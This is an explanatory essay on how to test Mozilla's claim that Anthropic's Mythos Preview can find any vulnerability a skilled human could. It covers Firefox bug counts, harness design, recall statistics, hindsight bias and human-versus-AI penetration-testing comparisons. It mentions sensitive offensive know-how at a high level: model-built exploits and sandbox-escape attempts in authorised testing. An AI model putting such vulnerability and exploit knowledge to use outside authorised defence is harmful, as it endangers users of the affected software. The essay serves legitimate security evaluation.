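# Testing whether an AI model can find every vulnerability a skilled human could find

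## The claim and the Firefox results behind it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private data or running their own code on a stranger's computer. Software makers look for vulnerabilities to fix them, while criminals and intelligence agencies look for ones they can use. Until recently, finding them was slow work done by a small number of skilled people with some help from automated tools. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had caught up with those people. Mozilla said it had found no kind of vulnerability that humans can find but the model can't.

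A statement like that is about the bugs the model would miss, so counting the bugs the model has found can't confirm it. Checking it requires a comparison with what people can find, and there are many ways to get that comparison wrong.

### How people look for vulnerabilities

An audit is a search for vulnerabilities in a given version of some software. (Strictly, a "bug" is any fault in a program, but security engineers and Mozilla often use the word for vulnerabilities.) One way to audit a program is to read its source code and ask at each step what would happen if the input were not what the programmer expected. The other main way is fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, give the example of FFmpeg, a library that many services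 use to handle video. Researchers fuzz it by feeding it millions of randomly generated video files and waiting for a crash.

Fuzzing finds many flaws but misses some, such as one that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg. The program numbers the pieces of each video frame, but it also uses the number 65,535 to mean "no piece here". Real video has only a handful of pieces per frame, so no piece gets that number, and random changes to ordinary files are very unlikely to produce a frame with tens of thousands of pieces. Someone reading the code could notice that the number has two meanings and work out the flaw from there, but nobody did for 16 years, so code reading misses flaws too.

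The FFmpeg flaw is a memory error, in which the program can write outside the memory set aside for it. Such errors are common in browsers and operating systems because much of their code is in C and C++, which leave memory handling to the programmer. Memory errors are easy to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer flags the bad access as the program runs. Logic bugs are harder to confirm. A login page that lets in a user without a password performs no invalid memory access, so a fuzzer has no crash to detect, and somebody has to judge whether the behaviour breaks the designers' intended rules. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that for logic bugs they lose their near-perfect check on whether a report is true.

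### How a model looks for them

A language model by itself can only read and produce text. To audit a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it code, tools and instructions and checks its findings. The harness that Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic was simple. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps as often as necessary. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a bug report with a demonstration that others could reproduce.

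Without guidance, a model run hundreds of times would keep finding the same flaw, so the researchers assign each run a different file. The model first rates the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. The runs start with the highest-rated files and work down. Finally, a fresh copy of the model checks whether each reported flaw is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

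Finding a vulnerability is a different task from exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw. Early in 2026, Anthropic tested whether an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit bugs it had found in Firefox. The model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the isolated process that limits what a hijacked web page can reach. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. The increase is large, but it does not bear directly on Mozilla's statement, which is only about finding vulnerabilities.

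### What Mozilla wrote

The statement comes from Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published on 21 April 2026. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.) Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote it, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). It marked the release of Firefox 150, which included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the Firefox team had found using an early version of Mythos Preview.

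Holley writes that fuzzers cover some parts of the code better than others, and that elite researchers find what fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through the source. Computers could not do that at all a few months earlier, Holley says, and now they excel at it. Holley claims that Mozilla has not yet come across any "category or complexity" of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. Holley bases this on Mozilla's long experience of picking apart the work of the world's best security researchers, and judges the model "every bit as capable" as they are.

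The strongest version of this claim is that a model misses no vulnerability a skilled human could find, given enough time and resources. Holley's own statement is narrower, because it covers categories and levels of complexity rather than every bug, and only what Mozilla had seen by then.

Holley also makes the converse claim, that a skilled human could have found every vulnerability the model found. Mozilla had not yet seen a bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". Some commentators expect future models to find entirely new forms of vulnerability that people cannot understand. Holley doubts this because engineers design software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct. He worries in a footnote that as AI writes more software, the code could outgrow human understanding and its bugs could become more complex too. If the claim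 and its converse were both true, skilled humans and the model could find exactly the same bugs and would differ only in speed and cost.

"The defects are finite," Holley writes at the end of the post, "and we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." This forecast goes further than the claim, because a model could match the best human researchers everywhere and still leave behind bugs that neither would ever find.

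Holley argues that it matters whether a model finds everything people can or only nearly everything, because a defender has to deal with every flaw in a very large body of code, while an attacker needs only one way in. Browser makers had therefore quietly given up on bringing exploits to zero. Instead, they tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and so valuable that those attackers would hesitate to waste one.

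If machines find most vulnerabilities with little effort but miss some that people can find, defenders can run the machines over everything and fix what they turn up. The remaining bugs stay open to anyone willing to spend many months of expert labour on a single one. A well-funded attacker can do that, but a defender can't do it for a whole browser, so even a small class of bugs that only humans can find would be very valuable to such an attacker. If machines could find those bugs too, the attacker would lose this advantage, because defenders could also find them with little effort.

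### The search of Firefox

Firefox is a demanding place to test this because its easy bugs should have been fixed long ago. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team describes the browser as "scrutinized by security researchers for decades, fuzzed continuously".

According to Anthropic, the work began when its researchers asked Opus 4.6 to rediscover old, published Firefox vulnerabilities. It found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers had it search the current version of the browser for unreported bugs. It found the first serious one after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, they scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The work yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 reports were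 true positives. They must mean that the reports all described real bugs, not that every bug was a vulnerability, because Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that some reports had no relevance to security. The difference affects any count of false positives, meaning reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

Mozilla then built its own harness, which it described on 7 May in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its engineers had tried auditing code with earlier models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but had given up on doing so at scale because of false positives. The new harness used better models and could create and run test cases, so suspected bugs are dismissed if the model cannot produce a reproducible failure.

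The engineers built the harness on top of their existing fuzzing systems. At first they watched single runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Later they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, with each job searching one target file. They kept the core instruction simple, telling the model that this part of the code contains a bug and that its job is to find it and build a test case. The harness is part of a longer pipeline that removes duplicates, tracks and ranks the bugs, and gets the fixes to users. More than 100 people contributed code. Because the pipeline does not depend on a particular model, Mozilla could run it first with Opus 4.6 and then switch to Mythos Preview.

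Many of the early searches were for sandbox escapes. These bugs let an attacker who already controls the process showing a web page break into the more privileged main process. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding them. So that the model can imitate such an attacker, the harness lets it alter Firefox's code, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, has similar rules for people.

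Mozilla made twelve of the bug reports public early. They cover a range of browser components, and Mozilla says the selection was somewhat arbitrary. They include a 15-year-old bug that depends on how distant parts of the browser interact and a 20-year-old one in the code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. Another bug, which fuzzers had missed for years, is triggered by a very small test case with an oversized table. In another, the sandboxed process could pass a wallpaper image to the main process for decoding. Finding that bug required reasoning about which inputs the main process should trust.

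The logs also show that the model tried many times to escape the sandbox by tampering with shared template objects in JavaScript, and failed each time. Human researchers had escaped this way several times in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by freezing those objects by default. Mozilla takes the model's failures as evidence that the defence works.

### Severity and sources

Of the 271 vulnerabilities in the April announcement, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. A low bug is a nuisance, such as a safe crash. Mozilla also has a critical rating, which is technically the same as high but reserved for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

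A high rating does not mean that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check. It bases the rating on symptoms, such as memory errors reported by AddressSanitizer, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. Most such bugs would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because an attacker would still have to get through the sandbox and the operating system's defences.

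The 271 were part of a larger total. Through 2025 Mozilla fixed some 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month. In February and March 2026 the figure was 60 to 70, and in April it was 423. Mozilla breaks that number down by source, with the last 111 split only roughly into thirds:

| How the bug came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
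| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's own use of models accounts for roughly four fifths of the month's fixes. The 41 outside reports are the most relevant to the claim, but Mozilla does not say whether the pipeline had searched the same code, whether it had found any of the same bugs, or how many of the outside reporters used AI.

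The 271 doesn't match the count in Mozilla's public advisories. Mozilla grouped the bugs it found internally into three large entries for Firefox 150, which total 316 because they also include bugs found through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. It has since begun to publish one advisory per bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, still warn against judging a product's security by such counts, since software makers don't have to publish an entry for a vulnerability they discover themselves.

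### Since April

Mozilla did not present the April search as complete. Its engineers wrote in May, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox," and said that scanning was still largely confined to particular files and functions, chosen by a mix of human judgement and automatic signals. In November Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix security bugs. Outside Mozilla, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

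The model has also changed since Holley wrote about an early version of Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic released an upgrade, Mythos 5, which its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) ranks above every other model for cybersecurity. In October Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described critical flaws in browsers and operating systems that the company had found with an unreleased research model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

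## Wording the claim so that it can be proved wrong

Before testing Holley's statement on Mythos Preview or a newer model, testers have to decide what would count as evidence against it. People have read the statement in several ways, and a result that refutes one reading may not refute another.

### Four readings

| Reading | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The model can find every kind of vulnerability that people can | A kind in which people find bugs and the model, after a fair number of chances, finds none |
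| Difficulty | The model can find bugs as hard as any that people find | A level of difficulty above which people still find bugs and the model finds none |
| Every bug | The model finds each individual bug that people can find | One confirmed miss |
| Speed | The model finds bugs at least as fast as people do | A timed search of the same code in which people find more |

A miss is a vulnerability that people found, that was present and in scope, and that the model did not report within its budget.

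The category reading is weak, because a model that found only one logic bug in every hundred would still count as able to find logic bugs. It also depends on how finely testers divide the categories. If "memory errors" is a single category, the model passes easily, but if every bug has its own category, the category reading becomes the every-bug reading. So testers have to write down their categories before they see any results, and they need several bugs in each one. A model that finds half the bugs of some kind will miss five in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are good evidence that it finds fewer than half of them, but not proof that it can't find any.

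If the claim is about how difficult the bugs are, testers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as the hours that skilled people spent on a bug. If they call a bug hard because the model missed it, the claim is false by definition. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that involve distant parts of the browser, so the model can find some hard ones, but the examples don't show whether people find harder ones.

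The press often treats the claim as one about speed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* says the point of Mozilla's result is that "no human team could have found 271 of them this fast". In *The Casual Catastrophe of AI*, the technology writer Siegler similarly argues that people could find the bugs Mythos finds, but haven't and won't, because nobody has a good reason to spend a lifetime looking. Both could be right even if the model misses many bugs, since a fast search can still overlook some kinds of bug.

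Mozilla's sentence refers to "category or complexity", so it supports only the category and difficulty readings. But Holley's argument about closing the gap with attackers depends on something close to the every-bug reading. That reading is therefore the most worth testing, and it is also the easiest to refute.

### Comparing two sets of bugs

Let H(n,T) be the set of vulnerabilities that n skilled people find in a given version of a program when each searches for T hours. Testers have to decide separately who counts as skilled. Let M(B) be the set that the model finds on a budget B, which includes the human labour of running the model and checking its reports. The claim is that every vulnerability in H(n,T) is also in M(B). A miss is a vulnerability that is in H(n,T) but not in M(B). The converse claim is that every vulnerability in M(B) is also in H(n,T).

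M(B) should contain only reports that somebody has confirmed. Otherwise a model could pass by declaring every line of the program vulnerable. Since checking uses up part of B, a model that produces many false positives will have less budget left for finding real bugs.

Suppose that ten people search for 100 hours each and find 12 bugs, while the model finds 60, including 11 of those 12. The claim that the model can find every bug these people can find is false for these budgets, because it missed one. The converse is also false, because the people missed 49 of the model's bugs. The claim may still hold if it is about categories of bugs, and it probably holds if it is about speed. A headline reporting that the model found five times as many bugs as the experts would be accurate but would leave out the miss.

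Another ten people with the same skills would find somewhat different bugs, and so would repeated runs of the model. Any real test therefore compares samples of the bugs that skilled people and the model can find.

### What happens when people have unlimited time

The phrase "given enough time and resources" in the strongest version of the claim seems harmless, but it changes what the claim means.

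Suppose a skilled person has some chance p of finding a particular bug in any given hour. If the hours are independent, the chance that n people all miss it for T hours each is (1 − p)^(nT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If p is 1 in 10,000, ten people working for 100 hours each have about a 10% chance of finding the bug. If they work a hundred times as long, the chance rises above 99.99%. For every bug with p above zero, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as T grows without limit, so H(n,T) approaches the set of all bugs that people can find at all.

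Holley suspects that this set contains everything, and Siegler presumes that a capable person could find every bug in a system with enough time. If they are right, the unlimited version of the claim means that the model finds every vulnerability in the program, and it no longer compares the model with people. The converse claim becomes trivially true, because every bug the model could find is already in H.

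People searching for vulnerabilities reach no obvious point at which they have found everything. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate of discovery under simple fuzzing falls off as a power law, which has a long tail, so some vulnerabilities turn up only after a very long time. The paper uses a parameter for how much harder each new vulnerability is to find than the previous one. It was between 2 and 4 for the fuzzing, depending on the software, but only about 0.4 for the people who sent reports to a bug bounty programme, as a group. This suggests that people run out of new bugs much more slowly than a simple fuzzer, and that a longer T would keep adding bugs to H.

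To check whether a model had found everything, testers would need to know how many vulnerabilities there were. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. But *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives two reasons why this doesn't work for fuzzing. Testers can't always tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the method assumes that the two samples are independent, which a fuzzer's results are not. The second problem could also affect a comparison between people and a model. If both tend to find the easy vulnerabilities first, their results will overlap too much, and the estimated total will be too low.

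Another approach is to estimate how likely a search is to find anything new if it continues. *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that a fuzzer's next input will take a path through the program that no earlier input took. The chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability can't be higher than that. But as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, such statistics cover only the bugs that this particular fuzzer could reach. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a bug that makes an Android app fail only when the battery is low. The same limitation applies to models. When a model stops finding anything new, it may have found nearly everything it can find with that harness, but this doesn't show whether people could find bugs that it can't, which is what the claim is about.

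### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1951, might seem to settle the question against the model. It covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof is short when the property is "commits a memory error". Suppose a perfect detector of memory errors existed. Take any program P and build a new program that first simulates P safely and then, if P finishes, writes to memory it shouldn't touch. The new program commits a memory error exactly when P finishes. The detector would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

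So no model can be a perfect detector for all possible programs. The claim doesn't require one, because it compares a model with people, who have no known way around the theorem either. The theorem also doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program has a vulnerability, or building a checker that never misses a memory error but sometimes raises a false alarm. Strictly, it applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are too many for that to be practical.

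The theorem also doesn't prevent a search from finding every memory error that some input can trigger. A simple program could try all possible inputs in order of length, running each one a little longer on every pass. It would eventually hit every such error, but it could not determine when it had found the last one. With an unlimited budget, even this search would satisfy the claim for memory errors.

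Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a single program has a precisely stated property, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for it. If the proof is correct and its assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold, no person or model can find a bug that violates the property. Any report of such a bug is then a false positive, so verified code is useful for testing how often a model raises false alarms.

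Formal verification proves only the properties that engineers specify, so a program proven never to misuse memory can still have logic bugs. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* therefore groups verification with fuzzing, as methods that are useful for finding vulnerabilities but give little or no evidence about which ones remain undiscovered.

### Why both budgets need a limit

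Testers have to fix T and B before the search starts, so that the result could fairly go against either side. If B is open-ended, defenders of the claim can always reply that the model would have found a missed bug with another thousand runs or a better prompt. No experiment can refute this, because there is always a larger B to try. An open-ended T lets critics keep people searching until they find something that the model missed.

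A claim that could be proved wrong might read: "Given $50,000 of computing and 100 hours of engineers' time, this model and harness will report every vulnerability rated moderate or higher that ten browser security researchers find in this version of Firefox in 100 hours each." The numbers are only examples. The claim can be tested because everyone can agree in advance on what would count as a miss, and one confirmed miss would prove it false.

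After a miss, the model's developers may reasonably want to improve the harness or raise B. That gives them a new claim, which they should test on new bugs. Engineers face a similar choice when they fix the fault behind a software failure and need to reassess the software's reliability. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the test from zero is less conservative than keeping the failure and the earlier successes on the record and assuming that the fix has not changed the software's reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains why restarting can still seem cautious.

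### What a run with no misses shows

Suppose people find k bugs and the model finds all of them. If the model's recall on such bugs (the share it finds) is r, and the bugs are independent random draws, the chance of a perfect score is r^k. A tester can rule out any value of r that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. The lowest remaining value is 0.05^(1/k), which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall.

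| Bugs tested, none missed (k) | Lower bound on recall | Misses per 100 bugs that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65% | 35 |
| 21 | 87% | 13 |
| 40 | 93% | 7 |
| 299 | 99% | 1 |

A model that misses a third of all bugs would still find seven out of seven about 6% of the time. Tests that allow no failures are common in mechanical and electrical engineering. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls them a well-established technique and notes that researchers focus on how many runs are needed for a given level of reliability and confidence.

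The bound never reaches 100%, so no number of successes can prove that the model finds every bug. Even 99% recall may not be enough for a browser. If a browser had as many bugs as Mozilla fixed in April, a model with 99% recall would miss about four of them on average.

If the claim means that the model finds every bug, a single miss disproves it, but the model's recall may still be very high. To support a recall of 99%, the tester needs a sample of 299 bugs if the model misses none and 473 if it misses one.

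The 271 vulnerabilities from Firefox 150 don't count towards k, because the model found them itself. A bug counts only if testers know about it from another source and would have included it whether or not the model found it.

The bound also does not hold if the bugs are not a random sample of what people find. A public bug may have been in the model's training data, and a bug that is easy to collect may also be easy to find. Developers may also have tuned their system with the test in mind, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* mentions for its own field. In all these cases, the bound applies only to bugs like the ones tested. For example, a perfect score on bugs that fuzzers can find is little evidence that the model can find bugs that need careful reading.

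Similar bugs also don't provide independent evidence. Suppose 40 test bugs come from only seven underlying mistakes, and a model that spots one instance of a mistake always spots the others. The tester then has, in effect, seven trials, and the lower bound drops from 93% to 65%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a related problem using a nuclear power plant's safety system. They found that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software whose probability of failure is too high can still be very likely to get through long testing without a failure. They therefore derive more cautious bounds that allow for doubts about the assumption.

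Even a large random sample may contain no bugs of a rare kind. If one vulnerability in 200 is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 299 will contain none of that kind about 22% of the time. The model could then be unable to find any bug of that kind and still get a perfect score. So high overall recall doesn't establish the category reading, although the every-bug reading would imply it.

### Whether a person could have found it

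The converse claim is harder to test, because it is about a search that nobody carried out. Holley argues that an elite researcher could have found the 20-year-old XSLT bug, although no person had found it before the model did. The evidence Mozilla has described is that its engineers looked at the model's bugs and saw none that seemed beyond such a researcher, but a bug can look easy to find once somebody has pointed it out.

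Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short descriptions of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who had first read that a particular outcome was the true one gave it a probability 10.8 percentage points higher, on average, than students who had not.

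Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but this hardly helped, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. The difference was 8.7 points. Mozilla's engineers face a similar task when they judge what a researcher who hadn't seen the report would have found.

Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, was a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil that found no significant difference in its main comparison and a pooled effect of only 0.12. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*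 (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

Patent law offers a closer comparison, because courts must decide whether an invention would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how knowing the invention affects that judgement. In one scenario, the problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual instruction, and the patented solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. Of the participants who had not seen the solution, 24% thought that one would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who had seen it. For a fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic, the figures were 23% and 59%. Jury instructions that warned against hindsight did not help.

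*Not So Obvious After All*, a law review article from 2012, disputes that these results show a bias. It notes that Mandel asked one group about "a solution" and the other about the actual one, which is a different question. It also argues that a gap between the groups doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. In the article's own experiment, about an improved toothbrush, 48% of students who hadn't seen the solution expected one to be obvious, and 70% of those who had seen it called it obvious. When students saw the real solution unmarked among three that nobody had developed, only 38% called it obvious, but the figure rose to 58% when they first had to write down an idea of their own. Mixing real answers with false ones can evidently change people's judgements, but it doesn't reliably correct for hindsight.

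Hindsight bias doesn't show that Mozilla's engineers are wrong about Firefox, either. They know far more about browser bugs than these students knew about toothbrushes, and they may be right about all 271. But their judgement is much weaker evidence than watching people search.

Experiments on code review show that many people can miss a bug they would understand if it were explained to them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a short piece of code that contained a vulnerability. Only 66 found it. The researchers then told the others that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what it was. Another 20 found it, and 60 never did. In one version, the code failed to reject negative numbers. That flaw is easy to understand, but only 14 of the 66 people who reviewed that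 version found it without the warning.

What people find also depends on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 150 developers and found that asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. Elite security researchers would surely do better than these ordinary developers, but saying that a human "could have found" a vulnerability still means little unless the claim describes the task.

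A better test would have people search before they know the answer. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships the fixes, so outsiders won't have read them during that time. Testers could take a random sample of the model's bugs and give skilled researchers the old versions of the files that contain them. They should mix in files in which the model found nothing, because otherwise receiving a file would be a hint. The researchers shouldn't have access to newer versions of Firefox, since a fix can give away the bug. They should also get the same instructions that Mozilla's harness gives the model, which state that there is a bug to find.

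The researchers hand in their findings after T hours and see the model's only afterwards. The share of the sampled bugs that they found estimates how much of M(B) lies inside H(n,T), and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what would have been obvious. If ten researchers each search for 100 hours and all miss the same sampled bug, the converse claim is false for that budget, though Holley could still be right about 1,000 hours.

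## Choosing the human baseline

The human baseline is the set of vulnerabilities that a specified group of people finds in a given target, with given tools and a given amount of time. It determines H(n,T), the human side of the comparison, and so how hard the claim is to satisfy. People who are unskilled, badly paid or badly equipped find fewer vulnerabilities, so the model has fewer to match.

### Who searches

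*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) suggests comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That baseline makes sense for questions about general human ability. But in an audit of Firefox, such a sample would probably find no vulnerabilities, so every model would satisfy the claim that it can find everything the humans could.

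Trained people also differ widely in speed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives average solve times for several hacking puzzles by skill level. On one of them, beginners took 3.0 hours, intermediate players 1.69 and experts 0.62. A model that solved it in an hour would look superhuman if compared only with the beginners, even though the average expert was faster.

Holley's statement is about elite researchers, so they are the natural baseline for testing it. They are also the people a well-funded attacker would hire to spend months on one bug. But they are few, their time is expensive, and there is no agreed test of who is elite.

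Ordinary professionals are easier to recruit than elite researchers, and comparing the model with them shows what a company would get if it hired a typical security firm. If the model misses a bug that an ordinary professional found, the claim that it can find every bug a skilled human could also fails for elite researchers, since they could presumably have found that bug too. But if the model misses none of the professionals' bugs, elite researchers might still find some that it can't.

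Product insiders, such as Mozilla's engineers, know which parts of the code depend on unwritten assumptions and don't need weeks to learn the code. That should make H larger. But they have already fixed the bugs they noticed, and they may share the mistaken assumptions behind the remaining ones. Many of them have also spent months reading the model's bug reports, which could steer them towards the kinds of bugs it finds. Testers who include insiders should therefore report insiders' and outsiders' results separately.

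### What one reviewer misses

Even a competent reviewer misses many vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) notes, citing Edmundson and colleagues, that finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which makes manual review expensive. In their 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well partly because they were more willing to report.

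*Defying the Odds* (2024) describes a similar experiment with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Again, no participant found every vulnerability. Only four people (11.4%) found one of the flaws, and only two (5.7%) found another. People who spotted a flaw nearly always proposed a correct fix, so noticing it seems to have been the hard part.

The size of the group matters a lot. If each reviewer independently has a 5.7% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.943^n.

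| Reviewers | Chance that somebody finds a bug that 5.7% of reviewers find | Same for a bug that 11.4% find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | 44% | 70% |
| 50 | 95% | more than 99% |

With one reviewer, H would almost always omit such a bug, so missing it would not count against the model. With 50 reviewers, H would almost always include it.

Professional audits fall near the bottom of this range. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 audits by the security firm Trail of Bits. The median audit had three authors and produced ten findings. The auditors used automated tools in nearly all the audits but found most of the flaws by hand. A team of about three is therefore a realistic baseline for what a client buys, though not for everything people can find.

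Years of experience are an unreliable guide to skill, so testers could choose people by their results on a trial audit of other code.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

In a comparison from December 2025, the conclusion depends on whether the human baseline is an individual or a group. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents test the live computer science network of a large research university. (An agent is a model that plans and acts through tools, and penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The network had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection.

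The researchers recruited the professionals by word of mouth and through security communities and organisations, and paid each a flat $2,000. They asked each professional to work for at least ten hours and gave them access for four days. Everyone used the same kind of virtual machine, with a standard set of hacking tools, and had a student's access rights.

The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, as many as eight at once in these runs. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5. The other used a mixture of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as supervisors, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

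Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus complexity points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost the exploitation points and had a fifth of that number deducted as a penalty. For example, a flaw worth 2 points for detection and 5 for exploitation earned 7 complexity points if exploited and 1 if only confirmed.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
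|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second person | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third person | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. By number of valid findings, it would have come third. Two of its 11 submissions were false positives, whereas eight of the ten people had no invalid submissions. The person who won had done a lot of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before the test machine was ready, and so had more than the official ten hours.

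The study's abstract mentions both the second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and outscored five of the ten people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that an average American penetration tester earns. (The participants' flat fee came to about $200 an hour for ten hours.)

As a group, the ten people found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, with between 3 and 13 valid findings each. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Even the most productive individuals found only 27% of the group's total. With nine valid findings, the mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nearly every individual, but it found at most 18% of the group's vulnerabilities and missed at least 40.

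Eight of the ten people found a vulnerability ARTEMIS had missed, which let them control Windows machines through a remote-access device called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS had trouble with the device's graphical interface, reported some minor flaws in it and moved on. In later trials, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. These vulnerabilities still count as misses when testing whether a model can find everything a skilled human could, because nobody gives a defender hints about an unknown bug.

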